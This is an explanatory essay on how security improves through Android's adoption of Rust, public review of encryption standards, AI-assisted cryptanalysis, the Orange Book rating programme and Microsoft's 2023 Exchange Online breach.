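Android is far larger than qmail and changes constantly. Much of it is written in C and C++, which are memory-unsafe languages, meaning they don't reliably stop a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch. A program may overflow a buffer, or it may keep using memory after releasing it, when the memory may hold data that an attacker supplied. Either error can reveal secrets or let the attacker take control. According to the Android Open Source Project, memory-safety errors had been the largest source of Android's vulnerabilities since its first release.

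The Rust language gives programmers similar control over the machine but rules out most of these errors. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and the finished program stops if it tries to reach past the end of a list. In ordinary Rust, qmail's sum could still have come out wrong, but the program would have stopped before copying 4 GB of text into 0.5 GB. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware.

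Around 2019 the Android team began to favour Rust and other safe languages for new code, while leaving most old code alone except for repairs. In September 2024 Google explained that this could work without rewriting the old code because the number of old flaws falls once developers stop adding new ones. Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, depending on how long flaws last.

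Google also simulated a product that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to change languages, assuming that flaws last 2.5 years on average. In the simulation, the number of memory-safety flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code grew.

How quickly the old flaws disappear depends heavily on that lifetime. With a lifetime of 2.5 years, half of them are gone in about 1.7 years. With the seven years measured for OpenSSL, that would take almost five years. Google's approach therefore suits products that many people search for flaws, and it may leave the flaws that are hardest to find in place for a long time.

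Google does replace some old code. In the Pixel 10 phone, engineers replaced the risky modem code that reads replies from the internet's address system with a Rust version, according to Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband*.

### The fall in memory-safety flaws

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 in the bulletins up to September. Google also said these flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts and percentages.

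| | 2019 | 2024 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| All vulnerabilities | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other vulnerabilities | about 70 | about 114 |

Memory-safety flaws fell by 84%, but the total number of flaws fell by only about half, because other kinds seem to have increased by more than 60%. Android grew during this period, and researchers may have turned to other kinds of flaw as memory errors became harder to find. A program written in a memory-safe language can still check the wrong permission or give access to the wrong person. But Google says that memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe and easier to exploit remotely, so the danger probably fell by more than the total did.

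Google had also been making its C and C++ code safer in other ways, and it acknowledges that this may have contributed to the decline. Its timing and size fit the change of language well, but the figures can't separate the two effects.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025) reported that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's flaws for the first time. That share can fall just because other flaws increase, so a count would be more informative.

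### How Google arrived at a thousandfold difference

Vander Stoep also estimated that Android's Rust code has over a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential vulnerability, a buffer overflow in a program that reads images, which the developers fixed before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Taken literally, these figures give a 5,000-fold difference.

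An estimate based on a single flaw is imprecise. But if the true rate were as high as 1.1 per million lines, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of finding one flaw or none in 5 million lines. Even at that rate, Rust would have about 900 times fewer flaws per line than C and C++.

A more serious problem is that much of the Rust code is new, so people have had less time to search it for flaws. Even if they have found only a tenth of them, the density would be 2 per million lines, still 500 times lower than in C and C++. The exact multiple is uncertain, but it's hard to explain away a difference this large.

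The unsafe blocks seem to cause less trouble than critics feared. They make up about 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws if they were as error-prone as C. Vander Stoep suggests that programmers take more care with these blocks and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

A month after Google's estimate, OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) recorded a memory-corruption flaw in an unsafe part of the Rust version of Binder, the Linux kernel component that lets Android programs communicate. The entry gives the flaw a high severity score, but Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2025), a kernel maintainer, said it could only cause a crash. He called it the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel and noted that the project had issued 159 for C code that day. Most of the kernel is in C, so comparing those counts isn't a fair test of the languages. Adding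 the Binder flaw to Google's estimate would double the density to 0.4 per million lines, still 2,500 times lower than for C and C++.

### Android's totals in 2026

The latest published memory-safety share is for 2025. The totals for 2026 cover flaws of every kind, and some are very high. TechRepublic's *Google’s Biggest Android Security Update in Years Fixes 129 Bugs* (2026) describes the March update as the largest since April 2018. In November, Abdullahi (2026) reported a larger one in *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*.

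These totals don't show that Android's code got worse. Android Enterprise Community's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025) announced that Google would publish full bulletins only once a quarter from September 2025, so the March total covers a longer period than older monthly ones. The schedule doesn't explain the November total, because November falls between two quarterly bulletins. People may also be finding more flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find.

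Memory errors have not disappeared either. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026), a blog post about the 85 fixes in a December release, lists a video decoder flaw that could write outside the decoder's memory and let an attacker run code without the user doing anything. In March, attackers were already using a flaw in a graphics component from the chip maker Qualcomm. A phone's record on attacks therefore depends partly on suppliers whose choice of programming language Google doesn't control.

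Google also decides which reports count as vulnerabilities. Li-Yates, a researcher who filed 95 reports in about a year, says in *justafewbugs* (2026) that Google closed eight of them as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities, but later shipped code containing fixes for them. Li-Yates is in a dispute with Google over rewards, and some of the eight may have been duplicates. Even if all eight were valid, they would explain very little of the fall from 223 to 36.

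### Starting early or changing later

Android's experience is evidence that a technology that isn't secure at launch can become more secure later. Its developers made the most dangerous kind of flaw much rarer without replacing most of their old code. But Android's users were exposed to a steady supply of those flaws for more than ten years first, whereas qmail's users were better protected from the beginning.

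Google could not have chosen Rust when it launched Android, because the first stable version of Rust came out in 2015. Safer languages existed, such as the PL/I used in Multics, but few offered the control over hardware that an operating system needs. Early designers also can't foresee every change in the machines that will run their software. qmail's careful design protected it as long as its assumptions about memory held and hardly anyone changed the code. Few large products can go with so little change, so they need a method that also protects the code they add later.

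Neither qmail nor Android isolates the effect of red teaming at launch. Bernstein ran a public beta of qmail for about six months in 1996, but he credits its record to the way he wrote it. He criticised security work that stops past attacks without correcting the engineering that made them possible. Google similarly argues that fuzzing treats the symptoms of unsafe languages, and points out that people still find vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed code.

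Bernstein and Google nevertheless both learned from flaws that people had already found. Bernstein studied his own and other people's mistakes for years and changed his programming habits to avoid them. Google used its flaw counts to identify which kind of error to eliminate. Developers could learn the same kind of lesson much earlier from a test at launch.

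## Encryption standards attacked in public before adoption

Designers of encryption standards try to learn such lessons before anyone depends on their work. They publish a design in full and invite other cryptographers to break it, often for years. Mistakes are hard to correct after adoption because both ends of a connection have to follow the same standard, so a fix may mean changing millions of devices from different makers. A fix also can't protect messages already sent. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

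Such a review covers the design only. Programmers can still make mistakes when they turn it into software, as they did with Heartbleed.

### TLS before 2018

TLS (Transport Layer Security) protects traffic between browsers and websites. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser and server choose encryption methods and agree on secret keys. The browser also checks the server's identity, and the server can check the browser's. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008.

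The IETF published these versions first and repaired them after each attack. Tools for analysing protocols were immature, few academics took part, and attacks seemed too impractical to justify urgent changes.

In 2009, researchers found a flaw in TLS renegotiation, a feature that lets the two sides repeat the handshake during a connection. An attacker could open a connection, send the start of a request and then pass a victim's handshake through the same connection. The server treated everything as coming from the victim. The IETF published a fix in early 2010.

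In 2011 an attack called BEAST exploited a weakness in TLS 1.0 that TLS 1.1 had removed five years earlier. Most browsers and servers were still using TLS 1.0.

The IETF was also slow to abandon the RC4 cipher. Cryptographers had described statistical patterns in its output by 2001. In 2013, researchers needed about 17 billion (2^34) encryptions of the same browser cookie to recover it reliably. In 2015, others could recover passwords with 17 million (2^24) to 268 million (2^28) encryptions. The IETF banned RC4 from TLS that year. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, a doctoral thesis, attributes the decision to develop TLS 1.3 to the many attacks since 2008 and to pressure for a faster protocol.

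### TLS 1.3 and its drafts

The IETF asked researchers to analyse the design of TLS 1.3 before it published the standard. The design went through 28 drafts, according to *It Takes a Village* (2025). Companies also tried the drafts on real traffic. *The Era of TLS 1.3* (2019) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, offered an early version in September 2016, almost two years before the final standard.

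Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled draft 10 of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof that a protocol meets a security goal or a sequence of messages that violates it. Draft 10 met the goals they tested, but they found an attack on a feature proposed for draft 11, which let a server request the client's identity after the handshake.

Suppose Alice connects to a server run by Charlie, who opens his own connection to Bob's server. Both connections later resume from stored keys. Charlie copies the random numbers and key labels from one connection to the other, so the two handshakes produce identical records even though their secret keys differ. When Bob asks Charlie to prove his identity, Charlie passes the request to Alice, who signs the record of her handshake with Charlie. Charlie forwards her signature to Bob, whose record matches, so Bob believes that Charlie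 is Alice.

The researchers reported the attack, and the IETF changed the design. In the final standard, the client signs a record that includes a checksum the server computed with the connection's secret key. Alice's and Bob's connections have different keys, so their checksums differ and Bob rejects the signature.

The same group's model of draft 21 revealed a subtler problem. If a client proves its identity after the connection is set up, it can't be sure whether the server has accepted the proof. This could weaken authentication in some implementations, and the final text includes a warning to programmers about it.

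### What people found after publication

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. In March 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described the first attack on the published standard, which they called Selfie. It affects devices that identify each other by a key they already share instead of by certificates. An attacker sends a device's own messages back to it, so the device connects to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error. Earlier security proofs did not cover this attack because they applied only when each holder of a key acted solely as a client or solely as a server. The IETF later published guidance on using shared keys safely.

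The standard also has a weakness that its designers accepted for speed. A returning client can send data in its first message, and an attacker may be able to replay that data to the server. The standard describes the risk and leaves applications to manage it.

Implementations have had more serious problems. In 2020 alone, researchers reported these:

- The wolfSSL library handled the order of handshake messages wrongly, so an attacker on the network could impersonate any TLS 1.3 server to a client using it.
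- GnuTLS servers protected their session tickets, which let clients resume a connection, with a predictable key for the first few hours after starting. An attacker could use this to bypass authentication.
- A malformed message could crash some programs that used OpenSSL.

A fair comparison gives each version the same time in use. In the eight years after TLS 1.2 appeared, researchers published several attacks on its handshake. With one of them, Logjam (2015), an attacker could trick both sides into using keys weak enough to break. In the eight years since TLS 1.3 appeared, nobody has published a comparable attack on its ordinary handshake with certificates.

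TLS 1.3 is some of the best evidence that review before release can improve security for years. But the IETF also removed RC4, renegotiation and other troublesome features from it, and its designers knew of two decades of attacks on earlier versions, so some of the credit belongs to the people who attacked those versions after their release.

### WPA3, designed with less open review

WPA3 is a security programme for Wi-Fi networks. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that certifies devices, developed it largely in private and began certifying products in June 2018. In April 2019 Mathy Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen published a set of flaws in WPA3.

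WPA3's main improvement was a handshake called SAE, which was supposed to stop attackers from recording a connection and then testing password guesses on their own computers. SAE converts the password into a point on a mathematical curve by trial and error, and the number of attempts depends on the password and the two devices' addresses. An attacker who could run an ordinary program on the victim's machine could watch that machine's memory use to learn whether the first attempt had succeeded.

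Each handshake therefore rules out about half of the remaining password guesses. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters (26^8), slightly fewer than 2^38, so about 38 handshakes should identify the right one. Vanhoef and Ronen reported needing fewer than 40, plus $125 of rented computing. They also found ways to force some devices back to older, weaker protection.

The Wi-Fi Alliance then wrote guidance for manufacturers, again in private. Vanhoef and Ronen found that one recommended option leaked information in a similar way. The eventual fix replaced the trial-and-error method, but devices need an update to get it.

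Vanhoef and Ronen argued that a more open process could have prevented the flaws in WPA3. But WPA3's handshake, SAE, had been in a published Wi-Fi standard since 2011, and cryptographers had criticised its design in public. Open criticism helps only if the people in charge act on it. WPA3 also has to protect short passwords that people can remember, which is harder than securing a TLS connection that uses certificates.

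Researchers are still correcting SAE. *What a Mesh* (2026) describes a formal analysis that led to 25 proposed changes to the standard. The working group accepted 19. It acknowledged the problems behind the other six but thought them too unlikely to justify a change.

### NIST's open contests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) often chooses encryption methods through open contests. Teams submit complete designs, anyone may attack them, and NIST eliminates candidates over several rounds. It chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind, from 15 candidates in a contest that began in 1997. A published attack can make a young cryptographer's reputation, and teams can improve their own chances of winning by finding flaws in their rivals' designs.

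In 2016 NIST opened a contest for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that should withstand quantum computers. It accepted 69 candidates and by July 2020 had narrowed them to 15, including seven finalists. One finalist was Rainbow, a digital signature method that its designers had first published in 2005. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for Rainbow's smallest proposed size in about 53 hours on a laptop. Larger keys could have restored some security but would have made Rainbow less attractive than its rivals.

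SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, relied on an approach from 2011. NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* notes that the attack broke SIKE completely in an hour on a laptop. No practical increase in key size would have made it secure. The attack used a theorem from 1997, which predates SIKE's basic design.

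The contest worked as intended in both cases, because NIST had not standardised either method when researchers broke it. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE in real browser connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic.

Public review was slow to find some fatal flaws. Rainbow's had been open to discovery for about 17 years and SIKE's for 11. If NIST had ended its review at the end of 2021, it could have standardised either one. At least two of the 15 designs still under consideration in July 2020 were broken within about two years. The designs NIST chose were probably safer than the average of those 15, because it favoured designs whose mathematics people had studied more closely.

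A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of what survival is worth. Suppose one design in five has a fatal flaw, and such a flaw takes ten years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery each year. After T years without a break, the chance that a design is fatally flawed is

0.2e^(−T/10) / (0.2e^(−T/10) + 0.8).

| Years of public attack | Share of fatal flaws found | Chance that a surviving design is flawed |
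|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 39% | 13% |
| 10 | 63% | 8% |
| 20 | 86% | 3% |

Five years of review would miss most of the fatal flaws, even though it is much longer than any launch test. The value of a review also depends on who is searching for flaws, and the searchers changed in 2026.

### Attacks found with AI in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a signature method that had survived two years of expert review and was in the third round of a later NIST contest. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field.

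The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the contest because it would no longer be efficient enough to compete.

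Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counted three or four earlier attacks by human reviewers that nearly succeeded, and a person reached similar results later the same week. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. The same was true of the attack on SIKE. Green also thinks too few people have analysed the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. He thinks this is true even of RSA, which dates from 1977.

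The Hacker News (2026) reports similar results for schemes other than HAWK. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, each of five AI models broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes. AES has held up much better. Anthropic's model made an existing attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack works on only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in the version of AES with the shortest key. It also requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

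In November, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on lattices with the kind of algebraic structure used in two standards that NIST had already adopted, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and both standards rely on problems about them. Cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) explain in their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack is far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

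The concern is how slowly the attacker's work grows as the lattice gets larger. In the simplest case, it grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the enormous constants, the work is 2^64 for n = 256 and 2^81 for n = 512. If it grew exponentially from the same starting point, doubling n would raise it to 2^128. Both standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so this result does not directly imply a weakness in either. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in them.

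Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses "have always existed", pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they have not published the details. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards or said whether they are broken or only weakened.

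Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discovery. Prince advises people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, both of which date from before 1990. If he is right, public attacks missed the weaknesses for about four decades. No attacker is known to have used them, so these methods may still have protected people well for most of that time.

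In the invented example, suppose that better tools cut the average time to find a fatal flaw from ten years to two. One year of review would then find as many fatal flaws as five years did before, which would greatly benefit designs still under review. But the tools would also expose 63% of the fatal flaws in adopted standards within two years, up from 18%. A standard's good record is therefore a poor predictor of its future security when attackers suddenly improve.

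CIRG therefore recommends preparing for failure as well as reviewing designs, by combining methods that rely on different mathematics, making each method easy to replace and standardising more alternatives. TLS 1.3 already lets the two sides negotiate how they agree on keys, so a website can add a post-quantum method without waiting for a new version of TLS. Replacing a method everywhere still takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their moves to post-quantum cryptography to take several more years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

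### Why this may not work for products that change monthly

A finished standard hardly changes, so reviewers can study the same text for decades, and removing a flaw has a lasting effect. But during the development of TLS 1.3, changes to the drafts often made an analysis out of date within months. Cremers and colleagues had to build a substantially different model for draft 21, which appeared less than two years after draft 10. The makers of a product that changes every month would have to repeat the analysis indefinitely or accept that it describes an old version.

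A standard is also much smaller than the software that uses it. The TLS 1.3 document is about 160 pages long, and a few researchers can model most of the protocol. A modern browser has tens of millions of lines of code, and TLS is one of its many parts.

Precise security goals also help. HAWK's designers had stated how much work recovering a key should take, so Anthropic could show that it takes less work than that by publishing code that recovers keys from a weakened version in a few hours. Bernstein and his critics, by contrast, could argue for 15 years over whether the overflow in qmail was a security hole.

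*The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) examined RPKI, a system that helps networks check who may direct internet traffic to a given address. It traced many security problems to vague or contradictory requirements in the standards. Programmers who followed the standards faithfully could still produce insecure software.

NIST could also drop Rainbow and SIKE because it had other candidates to choose from, but a company about to launch its only product has a strong incentive to patch a deep flaw and ship. It could still use long public review for the parts of its product that rarely change, such as the protocol that delivers and verifies updates.

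## Whether organisations keep the practice as they grow

A product that changes every month needs continued testing, which costs money and delays releases. An organisation may therefore cut testing back even when it is effective, especially if customers don't notice the difference. Security work declined in different ways in a US government programme that graded computer systems from 1983 and in Microsoft's cloud business, which had a serious breach in 2023.

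### What the Orange Book asked of vendors

During the 1970s, testers broke into almost every system they tried, but the systems rarely improved as a result. Marvin Schaefer worked at the System Development Corporation when it began selling penetration tests, and he recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that many clients didn't believe the results until they watched a remote user take over their computer. Others decided nobody would bother with such an attack. Fixing the flaws properly would have cost more than any one client could pay, so most wanted quick patches, and the testers found the patched systems easier to break into than before.

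The Defense Department hoped to solve this problem with a public scale of security grades. If its buyers asked for a particular grade, vendors would have a reason to build better systems. In 1981 it set up a computer security centre at the NSA, with Roger Schell, who had helped break into Multics, as deputy director. Schaefer became the centre's chief scientist the next year. In August 1983 the centre published its grading criteria, which people called the Orange Book after the colour of the cover.

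Steve Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* lists the evaluations that products passed from 1984 to 1998. Lipner reviewed the criteria before they were published and later led the creation of Microsoft's SDL. The table combines his figures with simplified class descriptions from the 1982 draft, which Schaefer reproduces. Products in each class also had to meet the requirements of the classes below it, and a product that met none of these requirements got a D.

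| Class | Main demand | Evaluations passed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users identify themselves and control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each person does | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 | Labels cover everything users can reach, and designers deal with hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A separate security core checks every access | 5 |
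| A1 | Designers use mathematical methods to verify the design | 4 |

These figures count new versions of the same product separately. Even so, only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above.

From class B1 upwards, the draft required vendors to remove any serious flaws that penetration testing found. Class B2 added strong requirements for resisting penetration. The Orange Book therefore treated penetration testing as one check among many, and at the higher classes it also set requirements for the system's design.

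The grades were all-or-nothing. KVM, an experimental secure version of an IBM operating system, met the design and verification requirements for A1, but Schaefer says it would have received a D. Its security core had no information about how several people sharing one virtual machine controlled access to their files.

IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on its mainframes, was the draft's example of a C2 product, but it earned only C1. Lipner recalls that RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. Schaefer blames a feature that let customers switch off the record of users' actions. Both say IBM was trying to avoid slowing the system down.

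### Why ratings arrived late

The Orange Book required little documentation at C2 and B1, only guides for users and administrators, test records and a short account of the design. By the mid-1980s, according to Lipner, evaluators were insisting on much more because they couldn't understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

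Evaluators and vendors also disagreed about what the criteria meant. They argued on an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. In a March 1988 entry, the writer defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant to security.

When a requirement was unclear, the centre issued a formal interpretation, which later evaluators treated as precedent. Schaefer says that each interpretation took weeks, months or even years. Meanwhile, the vendor had to keep paying its developers without knowing which design would pass. The interpretations also tended to add requirements, a pattern that became known as "criteria creep", and the new requirements applied to evaluations already in progress.

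By the time a product passed evaluation, its vendor was selling a version several maintenance releases newer, so customers had to choose between the rated version and the one with the latest fixes. The centre eventually let vendors in the lower classes update a rated product without a complete re-evaluation. During Schaefer's time there, its staff couldn't agree on how to handle such updates at B2 or above. Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor gave up.

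### Why buyers chose other systems

The centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move up as demand for secure systems grew, but demand stayed low. Digital Equipment, a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, but stopped selling it and gave it to a consulting company.

Commercial customers had little use for labels designed to keep secret files from people without a security clearance, and military users often found them awkward. Schaefer describes ADEPT-50, an earlier system used in the Pentagon during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those files could open it. As a result, people often created files that they or their colleagues could not open later. Lipner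 says that in a later Navy experiment with military email, similar rules made the system almost unusable.

Procurement rules caused further trouble. After Multics earned a B2 rating, the Air Force wanted to require B2 or its equivalent in a purchase. The procurement officer refused because only Multics could have qualified in time, which would have left no competition. Other buyers demanded A1 systems when B1 would have been enough. Schaefer could not even persuade the centre's director or most of its office chiefs to use the commercial products the centre had rated.

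In the late 1980s, the centre lowered its target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". This worked better. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and the features that level required are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

He also reports that when researchers began publicly demonstrating flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. In 2014 the US successor to the programme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. This is better evidence against the lower classes than the higher ones, because 61 of the 76 Orange Book evaluations were below B2. A product needed certain security features to earn a C2 rating, but it could still contain many flaws.

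Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He had built a competing approach at Microsoft, so he had reason to be critical. But Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book and still defends its simple scale, agrees that the slow evaluations drove vendors away.

### Whether the best-rated systems needed patches

Few vendors reached the Orange Book's top classes, but the systems that did may have been as secure as hoped. At a conference in December 2013, Schell argued that a highly rated system should never need a security patch. According to Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), his examples were Multics, rated B2, and BLACKER, an A1 system that protected military network traffic. Former NSA employees in the audience said the agency had run at least one Multics system for several years without patching it.

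Richard Smith, who writes Cryptosmith and was on the conference panel, replied that such software was "too hard to patch" rather than free of bugs. He argued that when people can't safely change a program, they change its surroundings by adding physical security, restricting connections and following special procedures. He considered this another form of patching.

Smith had worked with two Multics systems. Honeywell updated one occasionally, and the NSA added security to the other before putting it into use. He had also heard that BLACKER passed its evaluation but was judged unsafe to deploy.

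The evidence on both sides is weak. Honeywell's updates may have had nothing to do with security flaws, and adding a protection doesn't show that the existing ones had failed. Smith acknowledges that the BLACKER story is hearsay. But the NSA's experience doesn't show that Multics had no flaws. Few outsiders could attack that machine, and its operators may have left known problems alone because patching them was too much trouble.

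Smith's general argument is stronger than his examples, because the environment a program runs in does change. The overflow in qmail became exploitable only once computers had enough memory, and Bernstein relied on an external memory limit instead of correcting the code. A high rating makes such a workaround more attractive, since changing the software could require another long evaluation.

### How an old consumer key opened business mailboxes

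Microsoft had difficulty expanding its security work as fast as its business. By 2023 it ran email for governments and companies through a cloud service, Exchange Online. In May and June that year, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read email at 22 organisations. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the breach to a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

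When someone signs in, Microsoft's identity service issues a token signed with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who steals the key can forge a token for any account on a server that accepts that key, without knowing a password.

Microsoft had separate identity systems for consumers and businesses. The business system replaced its signing keys automatically, but staff replaced those in the older consumer system by hand. Microsoft intended to retire the 2016 consumer key in March 2021, but postponed this because it had trouble strengthening the system. Later that year, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys. It had not yet automated the work and had no alarm for active keys that were too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

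A consumer key should still not have worked for business mail, but Exchange Online would accept a token for a business mailbox even if it was signed with one. Customers had asked for a single place where their software could look up the valid keys for both systems. Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the shared code that checks tokens, so some applications did not distinguish between the two kinds of key.

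The board could not establish how Storm-0558 got a copy of the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer able to break its encryption. In September 2023 it published a blog post saying that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

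The group had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021. It got in through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects this intrusion is connected to the later theft but has no direct evidence. If the group took the key then, retiring it in March 2021 as planned would have made it useless before they got in.

With the key and the checking error, Storm-0558 could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft believes the group chose relatively few targets to reduce the risk of detection. The number of victims is a poor measure of how serious the failure was, because a less cautious attacker could have done far more damage with the same key.

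State Department analysts, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Their department had a premium licence that logged mailbox access in detail, and they had written their own rule to flag unusual access. The rule had produced false alarms before, but they investigated this alert and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took about ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens. The Commerce Department, another victim, had no premium licence, so Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs it needed to examine the earlier activity itself.

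### The review board's verdict

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It quoted Bill Gates's 2002 memo, in which he put security ahead of new features, and said the company had "drifted away from this ethos".

Besides the key itself, the board cited Microsoft's failure to detect the compromised device when it connected the newly acquired company to its network. Microsoft had also left a false explanation of the theft uncorrected for months. In January 2024 it disclosed that another group, which the US government links to Russian intelligence, had broken into sensitive corporate email accounts. The board accepted that any one of these failings might be understandable but thought that together they showed a failure of management.

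It also found that competitors had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had redesigned its identity system to record as many tokens as possible in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no matching record, so Google can reject it even if the signature is valid. Amazon's cloud service gives each customer separate keys and uses them to approve only specific actions, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key.

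Google made its changes after a group linked to Storm-0558 broke into its systems in 2009. This suggests a company can become more secure after a breach, but Microsoft knew about the same attacks and responded less thoroughly. The board's comparison relies partly on what Microsoft's competitors told it about their own systems, so it is better evidence that stronger designs were possible than that those companies were secure overall.

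Microsoft's decision to stop replacing its keys is some of the clearest evidence of misplaced priorities. An outage annoys customers immediately, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it, so a manager who judges a service mainly by its uptime has a reason to put off replacing keys. Customers couldn't easily correct this by switching providers, because they couldn't see how old the keys were.

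"Drifted" may be partly misleading, because the board does not show that Microsoft once managed the keys to its consumer identity system well and then became careless. Microsoft designed that system more than 20 years before the board's report, without an automatic way to replace keys. It may never have fully applied its 2002 principles to this part of the company, although Gates's memo had explicitly included web services.

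### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the board finished its work. After the report, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, cited its findings to all employees in *Prioritizing security above all else*. CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft* reported that he told anyone choosing between security and another priority to "Do security", even if this meant delaying features or dropping support for old systems. Gates had given much the same instruction 22 years earlier.

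In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation" (Reuters, *Microsoft faces heat from US Congress over cybersecurity*, 2024). In written testimony, he described plans to include security in employees' performance reviews (Smith, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, 2024).

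Microsoft's progress report *Securing our future* (April 2025) describes repairs to several of the weaknesses behind the breach. Microsoft had moved the signing keys for both identity systems into protected hardware and now replaced them automatically. A single standard library checked 90% of the tokens that the business identity system issued for Microsoft's own applications, and Microsoft reported that the figure was above 94% by November 2025. The shared library matters because the breach depended on applications that checked tokens wrongly, and one library is much easier to correct than many.

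Other work was less complete. In November, only about 72% of services fully complied with Microsoft's standard for security logs. Microsoft met its faster deadlines for dealing with cloud vulnerabilities 72% of the time, down from 73% in April, though it had widened the programme since then.

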